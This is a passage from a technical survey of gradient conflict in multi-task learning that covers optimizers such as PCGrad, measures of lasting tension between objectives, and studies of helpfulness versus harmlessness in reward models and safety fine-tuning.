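Mueller and colleagues tested this by plotting held-out performance against training loss after every epoch. Joint and single-task networks performed differently at equal training losses, which would not happen if joint training hurt only by ending at a higher training loss. In five settings, covering clothing pictures, photographs, faces, street scenes and language tasks, the tasks with large gains or drops in performance from joint training showed them within a few epochs. The gap was already present at training losses of around 0.1 to 1, in some cases a million times the final value, and it often lasted until the end of training.

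In the simplest setting, the target task had 25,000 pictures of clothing, and the auxiliary task had another 25,000 with either correct or randomly scrambled labels. The correct labels improved accuracy on the target task, and the scrambled ones reduced it. Both effects appeared while the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value.

Joint training usually ended at a higher training loss than single-task training, which fits the idea that conflict interferes with optimization. But this happened both to tasks that joint training helped and to tasks that it hurt.

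Mueller and colleagues then looked for some other property of training that could explain the gains and losses. They tried three:

- **Sharpness** is how much the loss can rise after a small change in the parameters.
- **Gradient variance** is how much the gradient differs between batches.
- **Early gradient size** is the average squared length of the gradient early in training, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions.

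Lower values of these three properties have accompanied better generalization in single-task training, but none of them explained transfer here. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs divided into 20 tasks, joint training raised sharpness by 0.05 for both fish and medium-sized mammals. Accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points for fish and fell by 2.9 for the mammals. In the clothing experiment, all three properties were at least as good as in single-task training, even with the scrambled labels.

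#### The effect of more or less conflict

Mueller and colleagues varied the amount of conflict by training three CIFAR-100 target tasks with random sets of 1, 4, 9 or 19 partner tasks. They measured the cosine between the target's gradient and the combined gradient of all the tasks, averaged over many batches and over training. The table gives the absolute value of the correlation between this cosine and each outcome.

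| Target | Sharpness | Gradient variance | Early gradient size | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Vehicles 2 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Fish | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The correlations with the three training properties are all negative, so less similar gradients went with worse optimization. The correlations with test accuracy are not significant for Flowers and Vehicles 2. Their p-values of 0.34 and 0.27 imply about 30 networks per target, so these results do not rule out a moderate relationship.

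The most striking case is fish, where gradient similarity has a strong negative correlation with test accuracy. Fish did best with the partners whose combined gradient was least like its own.

This may have more to do with the number of partners than with conflict. The target's own gradient is part of the combined gradient, and its share shrinks as partners join. If all the gradients had equal length and were at right angles, the cosine between the target's gradient and the combined one would be 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for twenty. The measured values ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 and were never negative, so Fish may have benefited from having more partners. The experiment still shows that a target can benefit from training in a direction quite unlike its own gradient.

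Measuring conflict at a different point in training may not make it a better predictor. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Royer and colleagues found that conflict near the end of training had no bearing on generalization, and that conflict at the start correlated only partially with transfer.

Part of the reason training loss is such a poor guide is that a large network can fit the same training data in many ways, and joint training affects which way it finds. Lippl and Lindsey, in *Implicit regularization of multi-task learning and finetuning in overparameterized neural networks*, analysed this in a simplified two-layer linear network. They found that joint training favours solutions that minimize the following quantity:

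$$\sum_{f} \sqrt{w_{f,1}^2 + w_{f,2}^2}$$

Here w is the weight that each of two tasks puts on feature f. If each task needs a single weight of 1, the sum is 1.41 when they use the same feature and 2 when they use different ones. Joint training therefore favours shared features even when shared and separate features both fit the training data perfectly. This should help if the tasks depend on the same features and may hurt if they don't.

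#### Mismatched inputs

Negative transfer can also occur between tasks with nearly the same solution. In a simulation, Wu and colleagues trained a linear model on a target task together with one of two source tasks. Both sources had the same true weights, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the target's. The sources differed only in their inputs. The first source's inputs varied most in the same directions as the target's, while the second's varied most in other directions.

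Training with the first source improved results on the target, while training with the second made them worse until that source had enough examples to determine the weights that mattered for the target. Comparing the tasks' solutions would not have revealed this difference, because the two sources had identical solutions.

The gradient cosine might not reveal the problem either. Suppose two linear tasks both have true weights (1, 1), and training starts at (0, 0). The first task's two inputs have variances of 100 and 1, and the second's have variances of 1 and 100. The gradients are proportional to (−100, −1) and (−1, −100), so their cosine is only 0.02, even though the same weights are perfect for both tasks. Because the gradients don't conflict, PCGrad would leave them unchanged.

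Wu and colleagues also prove that a source with enough examples gives a good solution for the target. Their proof requires that the sine of the angle between the two tasks' weights, multiplied by the condition number of the target's inputs (roughly, how unevenly they vary), be at most 1/3. In the simulation that motivates the theorem, the sine is 0.28, so the condition number could be at most about 1.2. The target's inputs varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others, so the theorem doesn't cover this simulation.

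Their remedy adjusts the inputs instead of the gradients. Each task gets a trainable matrix that transforms its inputs before they reach the shared layers. On five language tasks, this raised BERT's average score by 2.35%.

### Does removing the conflict restore performance?

Kurin and colleagues compared minimizing the unweighted sum of the losses with PCGrad, Gradient Sign Dropout and several other specialized optimizers. They tested on overlapping handwritten digits, CelebA faces, street scenes and the Meta-World robot tasks, and used standard regularization when training with the unweighted sum. No specialized optimizer consistently outperformed the unweighted sum.

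This included Meta-World, where PCGrad had seemed most impressive. Kurin and colleagues gave every method a larger memory of past experience, a penalty on large weights and a more stable way of rescaling rewards. With these changes, the plain sum did as well as PCGrad on the ten tasks. On the 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly but not significantly higher. One run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

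Xin and colleagues compared the specialized optimizers with weighted sums of the losses. For each pair of languages, they trained 54 translation models using weighted sums, one for each combination of nine weightings and six learning rates, and plotted the best trade-offs between the two losses. The specialized optimizers all matched these trade-offs but did not improve on them. In most runs, the task weights they implicitly set hardly changed, so the optimizers behaved much like fixed weights.

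For French and Romanian, the specialized optimizers did clearly worse on held-out data. A weighted sum with a 30:70 split gave the best results on both languages at once, while the specialized optimizers ended up close to equal weights. Removing conflict didn't address the problem, which was overfitting on Romanian, a language with only 610,000 training examples.

Poorly tuned baselines may explain many of the earlier successes. On CelebA, published error rates for the plain sum range from 8.71% to 9.99%, while the improvement reported for Gradient Sign Dropout was only 0.19 points. In the translation experiments, changing the set of three learning rates tried made six to seven times as much difference as changing the random seed. Repeating a run with several seeds therefore isn't enough to show that a new optimizer is better.

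#### Why the optimizers sometimes help

Kurin and colleagues suggest that specialized optimizers work partly by limiting overfitting. Some can stop before the total loss reaches its minimum, as PCGrad does at (0.5, 0), and others add randomness. On CelebA without regularization, most of the specialized optimizers delayed overfitting, but training on the plain sum of the losses and stopping earlier gave equally good results.

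Early stopping may be an incomplete explanation. Mueller and colleagues found that PCGrad significantly changed accuracy on four of the CIFAR-100 tasks. On all four, it raised the lowest training loss and reduced sharpness, whether accuracy rose or fell. If early stopping were the whole explanation, it should have predicted which tasks would benefit.

The two critiques also differ on task weights. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough for the street scenes, although one task's loss was about ten times the other's. Xin and colleagues got most of their best results on those scenes with a weight below 0.2 on the task with the larger loss.

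#### Replies in favour of specialized optimizers

A standard theoretical objection is that weighted sums can't reach every good compromise. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) explains that they find only the convex parts of the trade-off curve. Suppose a network can reach just three pairs of losses: (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). With weights that add up to 1, the balanced pair always has a weighted loss of 0.6, while at least one of the other two has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less. So no choice of weights selects the balanced pair, though many users would prefer it.

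This can happen when capacity is limited, but not in a network large enough to fit every task perfectly, because a single solution is then best for all of them. Xin and colleagues saw no sign of it in their experiments, even with small models.

A more practical objection is that searching a grid of weights takes too much compute in general, as Xin and colleagues admit. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of tasks. A specialized optimizer that finds a reasonable compromise in a few runs could be useful even if a fully tuned sum would match it. But its runs are slower. Computing separate gradients cut the translation models' speed from about 12 training steps per second to 5, and a plain sum could train a network four times as deep at about the same speed.

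Newer optimizers may also be better. *Quantifying Task Priority for Multi-Task Optimization* (2024) reports lower final training losses than earlier methods on every task in two image datasets, and better performance on most tasks. Neither critique tested Gradient Vaccine, which improved English–French translation by two BLEU points. Nobody knows whether a well-tuned weighted sum of the task losses would match these results.

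Reinforcement learning may be another exception, a possibility Xin and colleagues left open. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) argues that adding a robot's rewards together hides conflicts between them. Its method computes a gradient for each reward and applies projections like PCGrad's, giving some rewards priority over others. If some rewards matter more, as safety might, a user may want this prioritization even if it doesn't improve the average.

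Other recent work uses these measurements without the projections. *AutoScale* (2025) uses gradient cosines, gradient lengths and similar measures to choose the weights for an ordinary weighted sum. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) reports matching or beating gradient-based methods on tasks with weak conflict, using no more compute than ordinary training.

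Avoiding conflict can even make results worse. *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) studied how to choose which examples to label for training on several tasks. Avoiding examples on which the tasks' gradients conflicted scored 0.059, compared with 0.076 when the selection ignored conflict. Choosing examples with conflicting gradients and training with PCGrad did better than either. The paper's explanation is that the examples with the most conflict are often the most informative.

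## What persisting tension between objectives would look like

Opposed gradients alone are weak evidence of lasting harm. For example, the gradients of objectives P and Q opposed each other at every step, yet both losses still reached zero. A test for lasting harm needs a definition of that harm and a measure that distinguishes severe trade-offs from trivial ones.

### Three cases

Conflict between two objectives can take three forms:

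- **Conflict that passes.** The gradients oppose each other at some or all steps, but joint training ends with each loss as low as training on that objective alone would make it. P and Q are an example.
- **Tension at convergence.** When joint training has converged, lowering one loss further would raise the other. A and B are an example, since joint training leaves each with a loss of 0.5.
- **Tension on rare inputs.** The objectives favour compatible answers on nearly all inputs and incompatible answers on a few. Helpfulness and harmlessness might favour the same answer to a question about cooking but not to one about poisons.

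Tension on rare inputs also remains at convergence, but averages over all inputs tend to hide it.

A lasting tension may exist only because the network is too small, in which case a larger one removes it. But if the objectives favour different outputs for the same input, no network can satisfy both. This conflict can't arise when each task has its own head, because the tasks then have separate outputs, such as a depth map and an edge map. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* proves that a wide enough network can fit every task, but the proof relies on each task having its own output weights.

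A language model gives one answer to each prompt, so extra parameters don't resolve the conflict when one objective favours a detailed answer and the other a refusal. Reward models, which score a language model's answers, also have a single output, and *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in these models.

### The cosine at convergence

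Joint training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. Where that sum is stationary, its gradient is zero:

$$w_A\, g_A + w_B\, g_B = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_A = -\frac{w_B}{w_A}\, g_B$$

Both weights are positive, so one gradient is a negative multiple of the other. Either both gradients are zero, or they point in exactly opposite directions and their cosine is −1, however severe the trade-off is.

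The two-parameter example shows this if the targets of A and B move from (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0). Joint training still ends at the origin, where the gradients are now (−0.01, 0) and (0.01, 0). The cosine is still −1, but the amount by which each objective's loss exceeds its minimum falls from 0.5 to 0.00005.

The other gradient scores have the same problem. At the origin, only one parameter has nonzero gradients, and sign agreement on it is zero for both pairs of targets. With a step size of 0.1, lookahead affinity is −0.21 for both pairs, because it divides the change in loss by the loss.

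Optimization theory calls such a point Pareto stationary. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) defines it as a point where some weighted average of the gradients is zero, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The paper measures the distance from stationarity by the length of the shortest average that such weights can give. On the vertical axis of the example, this length is the height above the origin, whichever pair of targets we use. It measures how close training is to a compromise, but not how much worse each objective is there than at its own optimum.

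#### Noise and unfinished training

Batch noise pulls the measured cosine furthest towards zero when the true gradients are short. Suppose the noise in each gradient has a total variance of 0.01. At the origin, the measured cosine is then about −0.99 for the distant targets and −0.01 for the close ones. This gap depends on the batch size as well as on the severity of the tension. With a batch 100 times as large, the measured cosine for the close targets would be −0.5, although the tension would be the same.

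Noise on this scale is realistic for language models. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, measured the batch size at which the noise variance equals the squared length of the true gradient. In well-tuned language models, this batch size ended up between 500,000 and 1 million tokens. If each objective's gradient were that noisy, a true cosine of −1 would be measured as between −0.17 and −0.09 with a batch of 100,000 tokens.

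Real training may also stop well short of a stationary point. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the length of the gradient over very large batches. The length hardly fell for GPT-2, a small language model, and rose for an image classifier trained on ImageNet, even though both models kept improving.

Mild tension between objectives can look like agreement until very late in training. In the two-parameter example, with joint training from (0, 10) and a step size of 0.1, the gradient cosine turns negative after 22 steps with the distant targets and after 66 with the close ones. After 50 steps, the cosines are −0.99 and 0.93 respectively.

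A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and take a temporary conflict for a lasting one. If we change Q's loss to ½(x + 0.1y)², P and Q still share an optimum at the origin, but joint training soon enters a narrow valley where the cosine between their gradients stays at about −0.995 and the losses take about 700 steps to halve. A researcher could easily take this slow progress for convergence, even though the conflict will eventually pass.

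#### Penalties and additional objectives

The cosine has to be −1 only if the training loss contains only the two objectives. Developers often add a penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point. Suppose we add half the squared distance from the starting point (0, 10) to the two-parameter example as a third loss with the same weight. Joint training then ends at (0, 3.33), where the cosine between A and B is 0.83. Training has converged and the targets are as far apart as before, but the gradients point in mostly the same direction because both objectives would move the parameters further from the starting point, which the penalty opposes.

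With more than two objectives, the gradients can cancel even if no two point in exactly opposite directions. If k gradients of equal length sum to zero, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three objectives and −0.11 for ten.

### Measuring the size of the tension

#### Gradient length

The length of each objective's own gradient does distinguish the two pairs of targets. At the origin, it is 1 for the distant targets and 0.01 for the close ones. In a real network, the noise in the gradient estimates has to be removed first, because it can make an estimate long even when the true gradient is zero.

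The average squared length of a batch gradient is the squared length of the true gradient plus the noise variance, which is inversely proportional to batch size. Measurements at two batch sizes are therefore enough to solve for the true length. If the average squared length is q₁ with a batch of n₁ examples and q₂ with a larger batch of n₂, then

$$\text{true squared length} \approx \frac{n_2 q_2 - n_1 q_1}{n_2 - n_1}$$

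For example, if the average squared length is 11 with 32 examples and 2 with 320, the estimate is (640 − 352)/288 = 1, so by this estimate noise accounts for 10 of the 11.

Aach and colleagues get both measurements without extra overhead when several processors share a batch. Each processor's gradient serves as the small-batch gradient, and the average across processors serves as the large-batch gradient. Applying this to two objectives would require keeping their gradients separate, which adds some overhead. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) used the same formula on language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It compared batch sizes of 1 and 64 and averaged over 4,096 batches, using a single GPU for each saved version of a model.

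Gradient length is still only a rough guide to how much each objective has given up. With equal weights, the two gradients must have the same length at convergence, even if one objective has given up much more than the other. Suppose A's loss is ½(x − 1)² and B's is nine times as steep, at 4.5(x + 1)². Joint training ends at x = −0.8, where both gradients have length 1.8, but A's loss is 1.62 and B's is 0.18.

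The difference comes from curvature. For a loss with the same curvature h in every direction, the excess loss is the squared gradient length divided by 2h. The same gradient length therefore means a smaller excess loss where the curvature is higher.

#### Continuing on one objective

A more direct test is to continue training the jointly trained network on one objective alone and see how much that objective's loss falls. In the two-parameter example, continuing on A from the origin lowers A's loss from 0.5 to 0 and raises B's from 0.5 to 2. With the close targets, A's loss falls by only 0.00005. The losses for P and Q don't fall at all, because joint training has already brought both to zero.

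The test has to run for more than a few steps, because only the total improvement shows how severe the tension is. With equal weights, the gradients are equal and opposite, so the first small improvement in A always makes B worse by the same amount, however mild the tension.

The test also needs a control, because a network that hasn't fully converged will improve with any further training. The control should be a copy that continues training on both objectives for the same number of steps. Both copies should be scored on held-out data, since otherwise overfitting to one objective could look like recovered performance.

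Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained language-model agents on safety and then on helpfulness alone. The agents kept most of the safety gain. However, the second stage penalised the model for moving away from the safety-trained version, so the result may partly reflect that penalty rather than compatible objectives.

### Trade-off curves

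The set of best available compromises describes a tension between objectives most fully. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution improves one objective without making another worse. The losses of all Pareto-optimal solutions form the Pareto front, which is usually a curve when there are two objectives.

In the two-parameter example, we can trace the front by giving A a weight w and B a weight 1 − w and training to convergence. Joint training ends at x = 2w − 1, which gives these losses:

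| Weight on A | Loss A | Loss B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | Undefined |
| 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.125 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 1.125 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Undefined |

The close targets give a curve of the same shape, with every loss divided by 10,000. The severity of the tension is the gap between the front and the point where both objectives reach their single-task losses, here (0, 0). Xin and colleagues likewise measure interference by the location and curvature of the front. If one solution is best for both objectives, as with P and Q, the front shrinks to a single point.

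#### Stationary points that are not on the front

Every Pareto-optimal solution is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto-stationary point is guaranteed to be Pareto optimal only under conditions such as strictly convex losses, and neural network losses are not convex. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (Varam and AlHajri, 2026) illustrates this with a primary objective that has two minima, only one of which also minimises the secondary objective. From three starting points, weighted-sum training and four specialised optimizers all stopped where the gradients cancelled, with the secondary loss still above zero. The paper's method, which follows the primary gradient as closely as possible while still improving the secondary objective, reached the minimum of both.

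A tension can therefore persist at convergence in one run and be avoidable in another. Varam and AlHajri call a point where non-zero gradients cancel a "conflict equilibrium" and treat it as a failure of the optimizer. That is right for their two-parameter problem but not for their one-dimensional example, which has losses ½θ² and ½(θ − 1)². The gradients there cancel at θ = ½, and any move from that point raises one of the losses, so it is already on the Pareto front. The gradients at the stopping point look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires searching for better solutions elsewhere.

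#### Gaps and shortcuts

Weighted sums can't reach every good compromise, so a front traced by changing the weights may have gaps. In an example from *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, where three tasks share a linear network with a single hidden unit, weighted sums miss the most balanced compromise, a gap that would make the tension look worse than it is.

It is also expensive to retrain for every weight. A cheaper method starts from one solution and estimates how the optimal parameters move as the weight changes. Differentiating the stationarity condition gives

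$$\frac{d\theta}{dw} = -H^{-1}(g_A - g_B)$$

where H is the Hessian of the weighted loss. At the origin in the example, this is (2, 0), which matches the formula x = 2w − 1. *Efficient Continuous Pareto Exploration in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) builds on this kind of first-order approximation. It only covers solutions near the starting one, so it wouldn't find a better compromise on the far side of a barrier.

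#### Curves for language models

Recent papers trace trade-off curves for language models in different ways, and the method affects how much tension appears. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) trained models with five weights from 0.2 to 0.8 on harmlessness and helpfulness. Those runs show the middle of the curve, but measuring how far it is from the single-objective results would also require runs with weights of 0 and 1.

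Each compromise between two objectives normally takes a separate training run. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with its own method, which covers a wider range of compromises between helpfulness and verbosity by varying the mix of the two.

Another approach uses checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) took six checkpoints from each run and, for each method, drew a curve through those that no other checkpoint from that method beat on both measures. The curve shows the best compromises reached during training, but fully trained models with other weights might do better on both measures.

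Limiting how far training can move a model can hide the tension between objectives. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) varied the weight on helpfulness while holding the model to a fixed distance from its starting point, measured by how much its answers changed. If training can move only one unit from (0, 10) in the two-parameter example, the best solution for A has losses of 40.95 for A and 41.15 for B, and the best solution for B reverses these losses. The objectives seem almost perfectly compatible because training cannot get near either target.

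The same paper shows that the front depends on how the model is used. Its method did no better than standard training when the model gave a single answer, but it gave better compromises between objectives when the system generated several answers and picked the best. A front is therefore specific to the model, the training limit and the way of choosing answers.

### Training data and new inputs

A network that fits both objectives perfectly has no tension between them on its training data. Both losses are at their minimum and both gradients are zero, so the cosine between the gradients is undefined and a measured value would be mostly noise. The objectives may still conflict on new inputs.

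Suppose a model outputs b + mx for an input x. The best output for every input is 1 under objective A and −1 under objective B. A's only training example has x = 1, and B's has x = −1. The model fits both examples exactly with m = 1 and b = 0. For a new input of x = 0, it outputs 0, which gives each objective a loss of 0.5. No measurement on the two training examples would reveal this conflict at x = 0.

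The same could happen when helpfulness data consist mostly of harmless requests and harmlessness data mostly of dangerous ones. A large model could learn the right answer to every training prompt, and the conflict between the two objectives would appear only on borderline requests that neither dataset covers.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern with groups of examples instead of objectives. Large networks fitted every group's training data perfectly but did poorly on new data from some groups. Training to minimise the worst group's loss didn't help by itself, because every group's training loss was already close to zero. Combining it with stronger regularisation or early stopping raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points.

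Tension can also exist on training data but not on held-out data. In the French and Romanian experiment by Xin and colleagues, one weighting gave the best held-out results on both languages, but lowering one language's training loss still raised the other's.

The obvious remedy is to measure gradients on held-out data, where the cosine doesn't have to be −1 because training didn't minimise the held-out losses. In the two-parameter example, if training on the original targets ends at the origin and the held-out targets are (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5), the held-out cosine is −0.6. If the held-out targets are instead (0.01, 0.5) and (−0.01, 0.5), it is above 0.99, because both objectives would benefit from the same upward correction. A positive held-out cosine may therefore mean only that the errors shared by both objectives are larger than the disagreement between them.

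### How averages hide rare conflict

Suppose we compute each objective's gradient on every prompt and take the dot product of the two, and it is 0.3 on 99% of prompts and −1 on the remaining 1%. The mean is 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.287, close to the 0.3 we would get with no conflict. The mean would turn negative only if the objectives conflicted on more than about 23% of prompts.

Researchers usually average the gradients first and then take the dot product, which hides rare conflict even more. Say that each common prompt gives both objectives the same gradient u, with a squared length of 0.3. Each rare prompt gives A a gradient v and B the opposite, −v, with a squared length of 1 and at right angles to u. The average gradients are 0.99u + 0.01v and 0.99u − 0.01v. Their dot product is

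$$0.99^2 \times 0.3 - 0.01^2 \times 1 \approx 0.294$$

and their cosine is 0.9993. The rare conflict now subtracts only 0.0001, compared with 0.01 before, because its frequency is squared. Small batches add another problem. With 32 random prompts, 72% of batches would contain no rare prompts at all.

Once the network fits the common prompts, u becomes zero. The remaining gradients are 0.01v and −0.01v, so the cosine is −1 and each gradient has length 0.01. Both values are the same as for the close targets at (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0), where the tension was trivial. But if the conflict raises each objective's loss by 0.5 on every rare prompt, the average increase is 0.005, a hundred times higher than with the close targets. The entire increase falls on 1% of prompts, which could be the ones that matter most for safety.

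Rare groups of examples with opposite effects occur in real networks. In ordinary training on a single objective, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) found groups of outliers for which lowering the loss on one group raised it on others (*Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*).

To find rare tension, researchers have to score prompts individually and look at the worst results instead of the mean. Each prompt must be scorable under both objectives, which rules out datasets that label each prompt for only one. If a conflict affects 1% of prompts, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected prompt. If it affects one in 10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 prompts. A targeted search could take much less work, for example by looking for prompts on which two single-objective models give very different answers.

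### Which measure detects which case

The table compares the measures on the three cases. Costs assume a jointly trained network already exists.

| Measure | Conflict that passes | Tension at convergence | Tension on rare inputs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine or sign agreement during training | Detects conflict, but not whether it will pass | Can't distinguish it from passing conflict | Usually misses it | One gradient per objective at each reading |
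| Cosine at convergence | Can be strongly negative if training is unfinished | Detects it if noise is low and there is no penalty, but not its size | Looks like mild tension at best | Gradients on large batches |
| Lookahead affinity | Detects harmful steps, but not whether the harm will last | Detects it, but its size is unreliable | Usually misses it | One trial step per objective at each reading |
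| Gradient length with noise removed | Near zero once training has converged | Gives a rough idea of its size | Small on average, but larger on suspect prompts | Thousands of batches for each objective |
| Transfer gain | No lasting loss | Measures the loss, along with effects of capacity and data | Detects it only if the test scores those inputs separately | One full training run per objective |
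| Continuing on one objective | Nothing recovered beyond the control | Measures the recoverable loss | Detects it only if the test scores those inputs separately | One shorter run per objective, plus a control |
| Pareto front from retraining | Shrinks to a point | Measures the trade-off at each weighting | Detects it only if the test scores those inputs separately | One full run per weighting, or several with tuning |
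| Scoring each prompt separately | Can't show whether it will pass from one checkpoint | Shows which prompts are in conflict | Detects it if the sample includes such prompts | Two gradients per prompt, for hundreds to tens of thousands of prompts |

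## Measurements on helpfulness, safety and other alignment objectives

Most published studies of alignment objectives report either final scores or gradients, and only a few report both. Final scores are the better starting point because they show the size of the trade-offs that gradient measurements would have to detect.

### Reward models trained on helpfulness, harmlessness or both

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, by Tanwar and Atanasova, comes closest to a transfer matrix. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of answer pairs with separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts, and trained reward models to score the preferred answer in each pair higher. They trained six language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both, with three random seeds per condition, for a total of 54 reward models.

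The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs that each model ranked correctly. Each model was tested on the same kind of pairs it was trained on, so the models trained on both objectives were tested on both kinds.

| Starting model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 |
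| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 |

The mixed model did worse than both specialists in every row, so joint training reduced performance overall. These scores don't show which objective was harmed. For SmolLM2, the gap between the mixed model and the specialists' average shrinks from 6.0 points to 4.0 and then 1.0 as the model grows, which suggests that limited capacity caused much of the drop. The GPT-2 models don't follow this pattern, although scores for the mixed version of GPT-2 large varied a lot between seeds.

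Tanwar and Atanasova also tested the models on 25 sets of comparisons from public benchmarks. Averaging their published scores gives a small transfer matrix:

| Trained on | 17 helpfulness tests | 8 harmlessness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 51.3% | 30.5% |
| Harmlessness only | 43.9% | 70.8% |
| Both | 50.3% | 60.6% |

Joint training lowered performance by about one point on helpfulness and ten on harmlessness. The ten-point drop is hard to interpret, because the harmlessness specialist mostly just preferred refusals. This is visible on the XSTest benchmark, which includes both prompts that a model should refuse and prompts that only sound alarming and deserve an answer.

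| Trained on | Should refuse | Should answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The specialists could hardly tell the two kinds of prompt apart, while the mixed model often could. The mixed model's lower score on prompts it should refuse looks like negative transfer, but it comes with a large improvement on harmless prompts.

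The paper's summary measure, "behavioural retention", has a similar problem. It takes the comparisons that at least one specialist got right and gives the share that the mixed model also got right. The average was 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests, while guessing on two-way comparisons would give 50%. On XSTest, specialists with opposite habits get nearly every comparison right between them, so even an excellent mixed model would seem to have lost something.

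#### Shared neurons

To find where the objectives interact, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the 10% of neurons most active on each objective's data. About half of the neurons on the two specialists' combined lists appeared on both. Random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. That baseline may be too low, because both specialists were trained from the same language model and probably inherited many of its most active neurons. Two specialists trained on the same objective with different seeds would be a better baseline.

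The researchers then set the shared neurons to zero in the mixed model, which lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Removing the neurons that appeared on only one list lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

In the specialists, removing an objective's neurons lowered scores on that objective and often raised them on the other. The paper concludes that these neurons suppress the opposing behaviour, but general damage to the models could explain much of this. On two-way comparisons, nearly all the specialists' scores moved towards 50%, with high scores falling and low scores rising. The harmlessness specialist's score on XSTest fell from 98.7% to 71.2% for prompts it should refuse and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% for prompts it should answer, as would happen if its choices had moved closer to chance.

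A more specific test copied activations from each specialist into the mixed model and recorded whether the two copies moved its accuracy in the same direction (+1) or opposite directions (−1). On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests, the average for shared neurons was −0.04. This is good evidence that the shared neurons encode the specialists' disagreement about refusals. It doesn't show that sharing them causes the loss in accuracy, because activations from any neurons that encode the decision to refuse would move accuracy in opposite directions if they came from models with opposite refusal habits.

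### Conflict from harmful data

Gradient measurements are more common in work on fine-tuning, where a model that already refuses dangerous requests learns a new task. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied services that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. They mixed harmful examples into the customer's data and measured the cosine between the gradient of the customer's task and the gradient of a safety loss.

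| Share of harmful examples | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

The harmful examples train the model to comply with the kind of request that the safety examples train it to refuse, so no model could satisfy both, whatever its capacity. But this conflict comes from the bad data, and filtering would remove it. For the legitimate task alone, the cosine was close to zero. The table is therefore weak evidence about whether helpfulness and safety conflict.

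SafeGrad applies the PCGrad projection only to the task's gradient and leaves the safety gradient unchanged. It also replaces the usual safety loss, which trains the model to give particular safe responses, with one that keeps its whole distribution of responses to harmful prompts close to the original model's. When 25% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the model gave unsafe answers to 53.8% of harmful test prompts after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.2% after SafeGrad. Accuracy on the customer's task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, was almost unchanged.

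The projection probably accounts for only part of SafeGrad's reduction in unsafe answers. With 20% harmful data, the rate of unsafe answers was 32.7% with safety examples simply mixed into the training data, 11.7% with the projection and the usual safety loss, and 4.4% with the projection and the new loss. The first two figures don't isolate the projection's effect either, because mixing in 100 safety examples makes them about one in eleven training examples, whereas SafeGrad computes a separate safety gradient at every step and gives it full weight. With only ten safety examples, the projection left 31.5% of answers unsafe with the usual loss and 4.6% with the new one. Testing the new loss at full weight without the projection would show how much the gradient conflict itself mattered.

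*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports negative dot products between task and safety gradients in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. This is compatible with the cosine of 0.02 for clean data, since noise around a cosine of zero would make the dot product negative in about half the steps.

### Harm without an initial conflict

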